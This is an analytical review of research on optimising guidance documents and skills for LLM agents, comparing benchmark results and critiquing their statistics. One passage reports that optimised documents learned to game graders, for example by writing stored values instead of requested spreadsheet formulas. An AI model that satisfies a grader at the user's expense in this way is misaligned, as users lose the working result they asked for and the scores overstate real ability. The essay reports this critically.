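*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divides a benchmark into training, validation and test tasks. The fixed model attempts a batch of training tasks, usually 40, with the current document in its context. A second model, the optimiser, reads the trajectories in small groups and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. It merges and ranks the proposals, then applies at most four. The fixed model then attempts the validation tasks with the edited document. In this step, called the validation gate, SkillOpt keeps the edits only if the score is strictly higher than the current version's recorded score.

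Rejected edits go into a log that the optimiser reads during the same pass through the training tasks, so it doesn't propose them again. From the second pass on, the optimiser also compares results on the same 20 training tasks before and after the pass, and writes longer-term advice into a protected part of the document. The gate applies to this advice too.

*TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the gate but changes the evidence behind the edits. The fixed model attempts each training task four times. If some attempts succeed and others fail, the optimiser looks for the earliest difference in behaviour that might explain the outcome. If all four succeed or all four fail, it looks for a pattern shared with other tasks. It also records observations that don't lead to an edit, because they can limit other proposed edits. In one example, a proposed rule required the model to output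 only the answer, but a successful attempt had included an explanation outside the answer field. The optimiser narrowed the rule to allow such explanations where the task permits them.

The table gives test scores, as percentages, for GPT-5.5 as the fixed model.

| Benchmark | No guidance | Expert's document | SkillOpt | TextualRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 77.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
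| SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) | 41.8 | 72.9 | 80.7 | 82.5 |
| OfficeQA (questions about business documents) | 33.1 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| DocVQA (questions about document images) | 78.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 37.6 | 38.4 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 83.6 | 91.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

These gains are large, but some of the guidance in the documents is about satisfying the grader. The SpreadsheetBench document instructs the model to write computed values into cells instead of formulas, even when the request mentions a formula, because the grader reads the stored values. A user who wanted a working formula would be worse off. A representative rule for LiveMath is to choose the strongest justifiable statement over weaker true ones, which is sensible for this exam but much less useful for doing mathematics.

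SkillOpt's headline scores on SearchQA, SpreadsheetBench and LiveMath also match the best results from trying several optimiser settings on the same split. The default settings scored 87.1, 77.5 and 61.3 respectively, and what appear to be the same settings scored 56.5 on LiveMath in another run. If Yang and colleagues chose the settings by test score, the headline scores are a little too high. Even 56.5 on LiveMath is far above the 37.6 that GPT-5.5 scored without guidance.

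TextualRL's lead over SkillOpt is weaker evidence of a better method, because TextualRL collects four times as many attempts from each training task. With Qwen3.8-27B as the fixed model, TextualRL averaged 71.0% across the six benchmarks and SkillOpt averaged 67.8%. With one attempt per task, TextualRL averaged 68.4%, so most of its lead depended on the extra attempts.

### What a gate with 50 tasks lets through

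Suppose a model solves each of 50 validation tasks with probability 0.6 on every run, and an edit makes no difference to these chances. With either version of the document, the model solves 30 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 3.5. The two scores tie about 8% of the time, and the edited version wins half of the remaining comparisons:

P(useless edit passes) ≈ (1 − 0.08) / 2 = 0.46

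The gate isn't much better at detecting small real effects. An edit that lowers the success rate from 60% to 56% passes about 31% of the time, while one that raises it to 64% passes about 62% of the time.

This example is noisier than most real tests because it gives every task an independent 0.6 chance of being solved, whereas a model will usually solve some tasks every time and others never. Suppose instead that a useless edit changes the result on exactly 10 tasks, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Gains and losses tie in 252 of the 1,024 possible outcomes, and gains outnumber losses in half of the rest, so the edit passes with probability (1 − 252/1,024) / 2 ≈ 0.38.

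Suppose the optimiser in the first example proposes 20 useless edits in a row. Both SkillOpt and TextualRL compare each candidate with the recorded score of the current document and don't run that document again. A lucky score therefore makes later edits less likely to pass, and only about two of the 20 pass on average. But the recorded score can only rise, so by the end it is the highest of 21 noisy scores and averages 36.4 out of 50, or 73%. The true success rate is still 60%, so the 13-point improvement would disappear on new tasks.

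Yang and colleagues accepted between one and four sets of edits on each benchmark and take this as evidence that the gate was effective. But in the example, the gate accepts a similar number of sets even though the edits do nothing. The test scores are much better evidence, since chance can't plausibly explain a 39-point rise on tasks that the gate never used.

Some validation sets may have been smaller than 50. LiveMath had 35 training tasks, so it would have had about 18 validation tasks under SkillOpt's default 2:1:7 split. At a success rate of 60%, a score on 18 tasks has a standard deviation of more than 11 percentage points.

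Huai and colleagues saw signs of overfitting, with edits that suited the validation tasks better than new ones. With Qwen3.8-27B on OfficeQA, the validation score reached 62.5%, while the test score was 47.1% after the first pass and showed no lasting improvement afterwards. The validation tasks may also have been easier, but validation scores rose much more than test scores on both OfficeQA and LiveMath. When they repeated the whole optimisation three times, TextualRL's average had a standard deviation of only 0.26 points. They used the same validation tasks each time, though, so this figure doesn't include variation from the choice of those tasks.

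Yang and colleagues tested SkillOpt without its edit limit, its log of rejected edits and its longer-term advice, but they didn't remove the gate, so these tests don't show how much it contributes. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) comes closer to testing this. A coding agent read one batch of trajectories and edited the document directly, without validation. The edited document beat four full passes of SkillOpt on LiveMath and DocVQA, but fell below its starting score on the spreadsheet benchmark. I would expect this pattern if most of the improvement comes from the optimiser's diagnosis and the gate mainly blocks the occasional bad edit.

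A more reliable gate needs more validation runs, and halving the standard deviation takes four times as many. *TeleTune* (2026) avoids new runs by scoring each edited document against stored trajectories. Developers can therefore use a gate when they have logs but no test environment, although the score only indirectly estimates how an agent would behave with the new document.

### Training a retriever on what helped

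Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExpHarness*, apply measured success to retrieval. Their system stores up to 2,000 short lessons in a graph that links similar ones. For a new task, it finds the ten most similar lessons, follows links to others, and ranks the candidates:

ranking score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness

The usefulness term includes a bonus for lessons that the system has rarely tried. A small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads the task and sets λ and how far the search spreads through the graph, but it does not attempt the task. The fixed model receives the ten highest-ranked lessons.

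During training, the fixed model attempts each task with and without the lessons, and the system computes a reward:

r = (score with lessons − score without) + score with lessons

Reinforcement learning adjusts the small model's parameters using this reward, and each retrieved lesson's usefulness score moves a tenth of the way towards r. Feng and colleagues freeze both the graph and the small model before testing, which avoids some of the difficulties of a changing task stream.

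The reward's last term makes it an imperfect measure of how much lessons help. If scores are 0 or 1, lessons earn 2 when they turn a failure into a success, but they also earn 1 when the agent would have succeeded without them. A lesson used only on tasks the agent would otherwise fail, and which leads to success on half of them, therefore has the same average reward as a lesson used only on tasks the agent would have completed anyway. All ten lessons also receive the same reward, whereas BEAM, described in the previous section, tests lessons by leaving them out one at a time.

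Even so, ExpHarness scored highest in both sets of tests. Across ten benchmarks of questions, mathematics and code, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 60.4% without lessons, 69.9% with ReasoningBank, 75.3% with the best competing system and 78.8% with ExpHarness. On ALFWorld and AppWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 38.3%, 52.5%, 55.3% and 62.3%, in the same order. Ranking by similarity alone lowered the results in all five areas that Feng and colleagues tested, so the record of past rewards contributed to the gains.

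CompSkill learns by comparing documents. On each of 318 practice tasks from ToolQA, the same model attempts the task once with each of two documents. Comparing them on the same task matters because a document used mainly on easy tasks will have a high success rate whatever its quality.

The calculation assumes that a document multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Suppose document A gives twice the odds of document B. On an easy task the odds might be 8 and 4, and on a hard one 0.5 and 0.25. In both cases,

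P(only A succeeds) / P(only B succeeds) = odds with A / odds with B = 2

The difficulty cancels out, and A wins two-thirds of the comparisons in which exactly one document succeeds. When both succeed or both fail, the comparison doesn't show which is better. CompSkill uses the comparisons with different outcomes to raise or lower each document's ranking, with a limited adjustment for the kind of request. It can also retrieve documents that similarity search missed but that won on similar tasks. Finally, a language model reviews the leading candidates, and the fixed model receives the chosen document unchanged.

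Eight of the 785 documents in the ToolQA library were guides to the databases, and the rest came from public skill collections. With GPT-5.6-luna, the agent completed 197 of 332 tasks without a document, 235 with the most similar document, 249 with the strongest competing method and 256 with CompSkill. CompSkill's lead over that method was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and Shen and colleagues had used these tasks during development. On 332 newly generated tasks, the agent again completed 256 with CompSkill and 245 with the same competing method. This difference was statistically significant, but the new tasks came from the same templates.

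Only 72 of the practice tasks gave usable comparisons with different outcomes for the GPT models, and 87 did for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. AppWorld and ALFWorld had at most eight such tasks, and CompSkill performed about as well there as the best existing retrievers. On three more ToolQA databases, with 31 to 33 such tasks, its corrections overfitted. A developer collecting practice runs would do best to compare similar documents on tasks that the model sometimes fails.

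### Training a small model to write the guidance

SEAM, the system in *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), replaces the store of lessons with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained to write notes for each problem. The notes contain an analysis of the problem, strategies, warnings and a step-by-step plan. The larger model that solves the problem remains fixed.

In training, SEAM writes several versions of the notes for one problem, and the fixed model makes one or more attempts with each. An attempt earns 1 if the answer is correct and the notes are complete, and 0 otherwise. Each version's average reward R is then compared with the rest of its group:

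advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four versions lead to success rates of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes text like the first version more likely and text like the last less likely. When all versions do equally well, their advantages are all 0 and there is no training signal, as in CompSkill's tied comparisons.

Li and colleagues trained the writer on 5,000 mathematics problems. With Qwen3-4B as the fixed model, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 50.4% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, and from 38.0% to 46.0% on the 2025 AIME. It rose less on easier benchmarks, by 3.4 points on MATH500 and 2.6 on GSM8K. Training Qwen3-4B itself with the same algorithm gave 47.3% and 44.0% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME but lowered its scores on both easier benchmarks.

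Notes from an untrained writer using the same prompt and format brought no benefit on AIME 2025 (37.4%), which is good evidence that the measured rewards improved the notes' content. It is less clear whether the trained writer gives better guidance or part of the solution, since it sees the problem and is rewarded for any text that leads to a correct answer. But Li and colleagues instruct it to give procedures rather than answers, and a model this small is unlikely to solve many AIME problems alone. Scoring the writer's own answers would show how much of the solving it does.

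SEAM stores experience in the parameters of its writer model, so people can read each set of notes but can't correct a bad lesson by editing a file.

### Writing a temporary document for each task

*Skills on the Fly* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillTTA, a system that keeps training trajectories and writes guidance from them only when a task arrives. It retrieves the three trajectories most similar to the task and gives them to a writer model along with the task. The writer model produces a temporary SKILL.md, which the fixed model uses once and the harness can then discard. Because this document serves only one task, it can leave out material that a permanent document would have to keep for other tasks.

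SkillTTA uses measured success to revise the prompt of the model that writes the guidance. It runs the same training tasks before and after a change to the prompt and records which ones improved or got worse. One model suggests why, and another makes up to four small edits to the prompt. Each benchmark has its own prompt.

The main static comparison is *Trace2Skill* (2026), which extracts lessons from individual trajectories and combines them into one permanent document. In these SpreadsheetBench results, GPT-5.5 wrote the documents and GPT-5.4-mini attempted the 200 test tasks.

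| Guidance given to GPT-5.4-mini | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3 |
| Static document from Trace2Skill | 39.7 |
| Three similar trajectories, unedited | 42.2 |
| Static document from SkillOpt | 47.5 |
| Temporary document, prompt not optimised | 54.5 |
| Temporary document, optimised prompt | 61.0 |
| Same, with random trajectories | 56.0 |
| Same, with no trajectories | 46.0 |

Most of the trajectories' value seems to come from general information. Random trajectories from the same benchmark added 10 points over using none, and similar ones added only 5 more. The trajectories may mainly show the writer what kinds of files, tools and mistakes to expect.

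The large lead over static documents also depended on having a stronger model write a fresh plan for every task. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own documents, SkillTTA scored 45.5%, against 43.2% for SkillOpt and 42.0% for Trace2Skill. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every role, SkillTTA's basic version scored 54.0% and used 6.4 times as many tokens as working without guidance, while a Trace2Skill document scored 58.5% and used 4.0 times as many. With larger budgets for writing and prompt optimisation, SkillTTA scored 63.5% but used 16.9 times as many tokens as working without guidance. Temporary documents can therefore do better than static ones, but they require extra tokens on every task.

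### Costs and transfer to other models

The studies measure cost in different units, so the table can't rank the systems, but it shows when each cost arises.

| System | Cost of learning | Cost on each new task |
|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | 21 to 214 million tokens per benchmark | Reading a document of 379 to 1,995 tokens |
| TextualRL | Four attempts per training task, plus validation runs | Reading one document |
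| ExpHarness | 20 to 40 hours on four GPUs | One call to a small model, then reading ten lessons |
| CompSkill | 636 practice runs for each model family on ToolQA | Ranking, one review call, and reading one document |
| SEAM | 53 GPU-hours | Writing and reading the notes, about 0.1 seconds in one test |
| SkillTTA | Collecting trajectories and optimising the prompt | Writing and reading a new document |

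Writing a static document takes fewer tokens per task when an agent reuses it for many similar tasks. SkillOpt used 21.4 million tokens to write its SpreadsheetBench document, which would be about 2,100 tokens per task over 10,000 tasks, or 214,000 per task over 100.

Developers can spread the cost further if the guidance also works with other models, but results on this are mixed. A spreadsheet document that SkillOpt had optimised for GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4-mini from 36.1% to 45.5%, close to the 47.5% it reached with its own optimised document. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano rose only from 23.5% to 26.5%, compared with 42.5% with its own document. On LiveMath, however, nano scored slightly higher with the transferred document (28.8%) than with its own (27.2%). SkillOpt's largest transfer gain, from 22.1% to 81.8% on spreadsheets, came from moving a document from Codex to Claude Code with GPT-5.5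 as the fixed model in both, so it shows transfer between harnesses, not models.

TextualRL's documents transferred more consistently. Huai and colleagues gave documents optimised for Qwen3.8-27B to two other Qwen models, which averaged 67.8% and 60.3% across the six benchmarks. The same models averaged 67.3% and 60.1% with documents optimised for each. One of the two was the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, so size alone can't explain nano's poor result on spreadsheets.

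Transfer between models is harder to assess for trained components. ExpHarness came closest to a system trained for the new model when Feng and colleagues moved both the graph and the retriever. It still performed worse than that system when moved from a larger model to a smaller one, and the comparison has no baseline without lessons, so it doesn't show that the transferred system helped. CompSkill's results with GPT-5.6-luna all used corrections learned from GPT-5.5, which is good evidence that corrections transfer between neighbouring versions of a model. A SEAM writer trained for Qwen3-4B raised a distilled Llama model's score on AIME 2025 from 24.3% to about 31%, while one trained for the Llama model raised it to 35.2%.

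Each SkillTTA document serves only one task, so only the trajectories and the writing prompt are worth transferring to another solver. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried three writers with GPT-5.4-mini as the solver. This tests the effect of changing the writer, but not whether a prompt optimised for one solver suits another.

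## Experiments that change the form and content of the document

An optimiser such as SkillOpt can change a document's length, layout and advice in a single edit, so a higher score doesn't show which change helped. To find out, an experimenter has to write up the same experience in several ways and test each version with the same fixed model on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues did this with nearly thirty kinds of guidance in the study that introduced the strategy gene.

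### The strategy gene study

The study uses 45 scientific coding scenarios. In each one, the model writes a Python program, a sandbox runs it for up to 120 seconds, and a script checks the results. In one scenario, the program analyses an earthquake catalogue, and 14 checks cover details such as the distances between earthquakes and the identification of aftershocks. The score for each kind of guidance is the share of checks passed in each scenario, averaged across scenarios, so every scenario counts equally however many checks it has.

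Two models took part, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, in 4,590 trials altogether. The main comparison gave these average scores, in percent:

| Guidance | Pro | Flash Lite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 41.8 | 51.0 |
| Procedural skill, about 2,500 tokens | 50.7 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Strategy gene, about 230 tokens | 59.9 | 48.2 | 54.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that how experience is represented is a "first-order factor" in whether it helps. They argue that the short fixed fields of a gene steer a model better than a skill, which suits human readers.

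The results for each model support a narrower conclusion. Only Flash Lite improved with the gene, while Pro scored 0.2 points lower with it than without it. Flash Lite did slightly better with the long skill than with the gene, so the gene's lead over the skill comes entirely from Pro, which lost 9.4 points with the skill.

### Taking the documents apart

Wang and colleagues then built the gene up piece by piece, cut the skill into sections, and damaged the gene in several ways.

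| Version | Pro | Flash Lite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 57.9 | 49.1 | 53.5 |
| Keywords and summary | 51.3 | 50.6 | 51.0 |
| Keywords, summary and strategy (full gene) | 59.9 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Full gene rewritten as prose | 56.8 | 44.1 | 50.5 |
| Full gene plus API notes | 51.8 | 51.2 | 51.5 |
| Full gene plus examples | 57.8 | 46.1 | 52.0 |
| Two complementary genes | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
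| Three complementary genes | 54.5 | 46.2 | 50.4 |
| Two conflicting genes | 57.1 | 49.4 | 53.2 |
| Skill's overview only | 51.8 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| Skill's pitfalls only | 55.3 | 44.9 | 50.1 |
| Skill's quick reference only | 58.4 | 44.6 | 51.5 |
| Skill's error handling only | 56.2 | 47.2 | 51.7 |
| Skill's workflow only | 52.6 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Skill's pitfalls, cut to about 230 tokens | 54.8 | 49.2 | 52.0 |
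| Skill's workflow, cut to about 230 tokens | 54.6 | 48.3 | 51.5 |
| Gene with the wrong algorithm | 49.6 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Gene from the wrong domain | 52.0 | 46.7 | 49.4 |
| Gene with its priorities inverted | 54.8 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| Gene with excessive constraints | 57.2 | 54.5 | 55.9 |
| Gene with an outdated method | 59.9 | 53.4 | 56.6 |

Keywords alone produce 2.5 points of the gene's 3.0-point gain. This is plausible because the keywords can name the difficult step, as "unit conversion" does in the spectroscopy gene. Adding a one-sentence summary erased the average gain, and adding the strategy restored it. It's hard to see why one sentence would lower Pro's score by 6.6 points.

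Among the skill's sections, the overview hurt performance the most and the workflow helped the most, though it helped only Flash Lite. (The published table puts the pitfalls section 0.1 points above the baseline, but the section's average of 50.1% is 0.9 points below it.) When Wang and colleagues cut two sections to the length of a gene, the gene still led by an average of 2.0 to 2.5 points, again because of Pro. Flash Lite did at least as well with either shortened section as with the gene, which counts against the claim that a gene is more than a short prompt.

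The results for fields versus prose are more consistent. Both models scored lower when the gene was written as prose with nominally the same content, Pro by 3.1 points and Flash Lite by 4.1.

The results for several genes at once are harder to explain. Two complementary genes lowered the average by 6.1 points, three lowered it by only 0.6, and two conflicting genes raised it by 2.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that related genes compete for the model's attention, but then three should lower the average more than two.

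A separate test covered failure warnings, with its own baseline:

| Version | Pro | Flash Lite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 57.9 | 41.8 | 49.8 |
| Warnings only | 56.8 | 52.0 | 54.4 |
| Strategy only | 56.9 | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| Strategy, then failures | 58.4 | 45.2 | 51.8 |
| Failures, then strategy | 56.3 | 44.7 | 50.5 |

Wang and colleagues report a gain of 4.6 points for warnings alone, the largest in this test. Part of that gain comes from a lower baseline, because Pro scored 57.9% without guidance here and 60.1% in the other tables. Against the usual baseline average of 51.0%, warnings alone gain 3.4 points, 0.4 more than the full gene. Attaching a history of failures did less well, averaging 52.0% with a gene, 49.6% with free text, and 47.8% with the skill.

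### How much of this could be chance

The three parts of the study have 1,440, 1,890 and 1,260 trials. Running one version once on each of the 45 scenarios with both models takes 90 trials, and all three totals are multiples of 90, so each version was probably run only once per scenario and model. The tables don't include margins of error.

As a rough calculation, suppose the difference between two versions varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is plausible when a crash can reduce a program's score from full marks to zero. The standard error is then 30/√45 ≈ 4.5 points for one model and, if the two models vary independently, 30/√90 ≈ 3.2 points for their average. The gene's 3.0-point gain would be less than one standard error. Pro's 9.4-point loss with the long skill would be about two standard errors, so it is harder to dismiss, although it is one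 of many comparisons.

The results for damaged genes support the same conclusion. A gene recommending an outdated method averaged 56.6%, 2.6 points above the clean gene. Wang and colleagues explain that an old method can still frame the problem correctly, and they may be right. But this lead is nearly as large as the clean gene's lead over no guidance, which is a reason not to read much into gaps of two or three points.

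Wrong content affected the two models differently. Pro fell to 49.6% with the wrong algorithm and 52.0% with a gene from the wrong domain, so the correctness of the advice mattered for Pro. Flash Lite scored 47.9% and 46.7% with the same two genes, close to the 48.2% it reached with the correct one, so most of its improvement didn't depend on correct advice. The study has no placebo text, and the wrong-domain gene is the closest substitute. Flash Lite may respond well to almost any block of instructions, or its one baseline run may have been unlucky.

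Disruption alone could produce some of this contrast. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, inserted stored records of web pages into a model's context and asked it factual questions. When they paired records with questions at random, the insertion corrected 11.8% of the answers that had been wrong and spoiled 14.5% of those that had been right. For a model that starts with a share p of right answers, the net change in percentage points is:

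change = (1 − p) × 11.8 − p × 14.5

A model starting at 41.8% would gain 0.8 points, and one starting at 60.1% would lose 4.0. The formula can't predict the gene results, because the rates come from a different model and task and some of the records contained the answer. But it shows how the same interference can help a weak model and hurt a strong one, whatever the text contains.

The prompts for the two formats also differed. The gene prompt told the model to "use it as directional guidance, not as implementation instructions", while the skill prompt told it to "follow its instructions carefully". A capable model that obeys a long generic package may abandon a better approach of its own, which could explain Pro's loss even if format and length had no effect. Swapping the two instructions would be an easy way to test this.

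Wang and colleagues derived the guidance for each scenario from experience with that same scenario, so these trials don't measure performance on held-out tasks. The three authors share equal credit, and one of them works for EvoMap, which develops the gene format and software for converting skills into it.

### The gains on CritPt

The largest improvements in the study are on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems. Wang and colleagues built an agent from the OpenClaw harness and EvoMap's Evolver software, then let it write and revise genes for about two days. An agent from February 2026 scored 18.57%, against 9.1% for its underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. One from March scored 27.14%, against 17.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 70 problems, the agents' scores equal 13 and 19 correct answers, and each gain is between six and seven problems.

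The March agent selected three genes for every problem, or 210 in total. Of these, 148 were derived from arXiv preprints, 18 were built-in advice on physics topics, and only 44 came from the agent's earlier runs. About 70% of the guidance was therefore closer to a literature review than to experience, and some of it was only distantly related to the problems, such as a gene that summarised a method for dynamic games.

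Even the 44 are doubtful evidence. A single gene, on designing Hamiltonians (the operators that describe a quantum system's energy), accounts for 25 of them. Its rule for avoiding sign errors in chains of particles appears word for word in one of the built-in genes, so the agent may have copied the rule instead of learning it.

The February agent relied mainly on its own errors and logs, so its result is more relevant to learning from experience. Its best-documented gene describes a general repair routine: extract the error signals, make the smallest reversible change, test it, and save what worked. But both comparisons were between a model alone and an agent that also had a harness and a store of guidance. Running the same agent with an empty store, and again with only the genes from its own runs, would show how much the harness, those genes and the other guidance each contributed.

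### The same trajectories as a workflow or a skill

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, kept the experience fixed more carefully. For each task, they selected five trajectories and turned them into two documents. The first, workflow memory, is a cleaned-up record of what the agents did. The second is a SKILL.md file distilled from the same workflows, with sections on when to use it, what steps to take, which failures to avoid and how to verify the result. They repeated this with six mixtures, ranging from five successes to five failures.

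Two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, then attempted the tasks five times each under every condition. The tasks came from three benchmarks of command-line work. In this table of success rates, the workflow column and the first skill column average the six mixtures.

| Agent and benchmark | No document | Workflow | Skill | Skill from failures only |
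|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.4 | 36.5 | 69.6 | 51.6 |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8 | 57.4 | 62.4 | 45.0 |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9 | 65.4 | 65.9 | 43.0 |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.0 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 47.7 |
| Gemini, SkillsBench | 47.6 | 51.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemini, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2 | 60.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |

Changing the document's format changed Codex's score by 33 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where workflows did much worse than no document. On Terminal-Bench-Pro, the format made almost no difference for Codex, and Gemini scored 4 points higher with workflows than with the other format. A general ranking of the two formats would hide most of these differences.

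In their main comparison, Jiang and colleagues made one attempt per condition on 88 tasks at each of the six mixtures, giving 528 matched sets of three attempts. The success rate was 59.1% without a document, 55.9% with a workflow and 61.9% with a skill. The rate with a skill was 6.1 points higher than with a workflow (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.4) and 2.8 points higher than without a document, though the second interval (−2.3 to 8.0) includes zero.

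The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 528 sets as independent even though each task appears in six of them, always with the same attempt without a document. The headline figures also use only one attempt per condition, a small sample of those collected. Averaging all five Codex attempts on the 88 tasks gives about 55% without a document, 53% with a workflow and 66% with a skill, so the benefit of a skill looks considerably larger than in the headline figures.

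To find out how the documents worked, Jiang and colleagues also had a language model read the three attempts in each set and label what the document had done. It labelled 65.7% of the skills as a "procedural anchor", meaning they supplied a usable procedure, order of steps or plan for checking, and only 4.5% as "knowledge injection", meaning they supplied facts the agent lacked. The other possible labels were a failure warning, no meaningful use, and guidance that made the attempt worse.

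One task shows what an anchor looks like. The agent had to speed up an online shop whose checkout fetched a user, some settings and the user's profile from slow services. The profile request depended on the user but not on the settings. An agent with the workflow waited for both the user and the settings before requesting the profile, and the checkout took 915 milliseconds, over the 800-millisecond limit. An agent with a skill containing the advice to start each dependent request as soon as its prerequisite arrived did so, cut the time to about 712 milliseconds, and passed every test.

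The percentages are less reliable than the example. The judging model's input showed which attempts had succeeded and included the skill alongside all three. The model labelled 10.4% of the attempts made without any document as successes guided by a skill, which is impossible. A human annotator checked how the researchers had built their categories of success and failure, but not the 528 comparisons. Facts and procedures are also hard to separate. "Convert the minimum distance to samples" is a step, but it is useful because it conveys a fact about SciPy.

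The two documents differed in delivery as well as form. The harness appended workflows to the task, so the agent always read them, but stored skills as files for the agent to open. According to the same judge, 10.6% of attempts with workflows ran out of time, against 4.4% with skills. An experiment that appended both, or stored both as files, would show how much of the skill's advantage depends on its wording.

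Brevity alone doesn't explain that advantage. On 26 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, Gemini succeeded 50.0% of the time without help and 47.7% with a short plan written from the task's instructions rather than from experience. Its success rate was 59.2% with a short template for testing the work, drawn from the workflows, 62.3% with the full workflow, and 79.2% with the skill. As in the gene study, though, the trajectories came from the same tasks the agents then attempted, so the skill could include much of the solution.

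### What failures contribute

In the last column of the table, skills written only from failures did worse than no document in all six cases, whereas warnings alone scored highest in the gene study's separate test of failure warnings. These results seem to conflict, but the writers had different information. Wang and colleagues tested warnings in a setting where the correct strategy was also known, and a warning such as "convert the widths before reporting them" includes the fix. The skill writer in the other study had five failed attempts and instructions to produce a list of steps, so it had to guess what would work.

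One success among four failures was enough for skills to beat the baseline in all six cases, by 0.8 to 19.2 points. This fits the earlier result that ReasoningBank did slightly better when it learned from failures as well as successes.

Jiang and colleagues also tested not telling the skill writer which attempts had succeeded. For Gemini on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with three successes and two failures, the success rate dropped from 74.6% to 40.0%. It fell about as far, from 79.2% to 42.3%, when all five attempts had succeeded and there was nothing to tell apart, so missing labels can't be the whole explanation. The two writing prompts also differed in wording, and a bad batch of skills could have contributed.

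### Rewriting skills without changing their advice

Form had a much smaller effect in Xu and Wu's *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026). They took 30 tasks from SkillsBench, which provides expert-written skills for each task. They listed the essential content of those skills and produced four versions from the list: general principles, a procedure, the same procedure with one worked example, and a detailed checklist. Each model attempted every task five times with each version. The table gives success rates in percent.

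| Version | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| Original skill | 67.3 | 50.7 |
| Principles | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| Procedure | 61.3 | 44.0 |
| Procedure with one example | 62.0 | 45.3 |
| Checklist | 58.7 | 45.3 |

Every version of the skill raised scores, by between 18 and 36 points. Replacing principles with a checklist changed the score by +0.7 points for GPT-5.5 and −6.7 for DeepSeek, and adding an example changed it by +0.7 and +1.3, respectively. All four confidence intervals include zero. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 8 to 16 points, so it can't rule out effects the size of those in the gene study. The results suggest that, for these tasks, giving the model the right advice matters much more than how abstract the wording is.

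Rearranging advice doesn't help if the advice itself is of little use. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four skills, one each for cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing reports. Gemini could research each subject but didn't work from trajectories. Huang then deleted sections from the skills and ran each version on 56 tasks with nine model configurations, three times each.

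The pass rate was 68.3% without a skill and 67.5% with a skill made up of task-matching cues and strategy steps, about 240 tokens in total. It was 68.5% when Huang added worked examples to that skill, 67.3% when he added reference notes instead, and 67.5% when he included everything. None of these pass rates differed significantly from the one without a skill.

This experiment did include placebo text, a skill of the same length and layout about setting up office supplies. It scored 66.9%, only 0.6 points below the full skill. Models already passed most of the query and reporting tasks unaided, which left little room for improvement. The skills sometimes made data cleaning worse. One task required filling in missing ages with the median, but the model followed the reference notes and copied the previous value instead. Huang found no consistent difference between weaker and stronger models,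 which is evidence that the contrast between Pro and Flash Lite is not a general rule.

### Short documents or long ones

The gene study supports using short documents, but Zhang and colleagues designed ACE to use long ones. They argue that methods for improving prompts suffer from "brevity bias", a drift towards short, generic instructions. In their example, taken from earlier work on generating software tests, the optimiser repeatedly produced near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". Such a prompt omits every specific lesson that might have prevented an error. They say that language models do better with long, detailed contexts and can identify the relevant parts without help, whereas people may benefit from concise generalisations.

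ACE's results are good evidence for keeping specific lessons in the document, but weak evidence that length itself helps. On AppWorld, filling the context with worked demonstrations raised the average from 42.4% to 46.0%, while ACE's playbook reached 59.4%. Both contexts could be long, so the written lessons must account for much of the difference. Capping the playbook for financial labelling at 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000 barely changed accuracy.

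The best evidence for trimming comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SkillReducer*. They classified 38.5% of the content in a sample of published skills as rules for the agent to follow. The rest was mostly background, examples and templates. Their system keeps a condensed version of the rules in the main file and moves the other material to files the agent can open when needed. Across 600 skills, this shortened the main file by 39% on average. The average task score was 0.684 without a skill, 0.722 with the original and 0.742 with the shortened version (p = 0.002).

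The improvement is small and uneven. Scores for skills from a curated marketplace rose from 0.743 to 0.831, whereas scores for those shared by the wider community rose only from 0.713 to 0.724. Gao and colleagues attribute this difference to length, with longer skills gaining more. The comparison also slightly favors the shortened skills, because the system restores material when a shortened skill fails a test task, and the scores come from those same tasks.

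What they removed mattered more than how much. On 50 skills, Gao and colleagues compared several ways of reaching the same length:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.921 |
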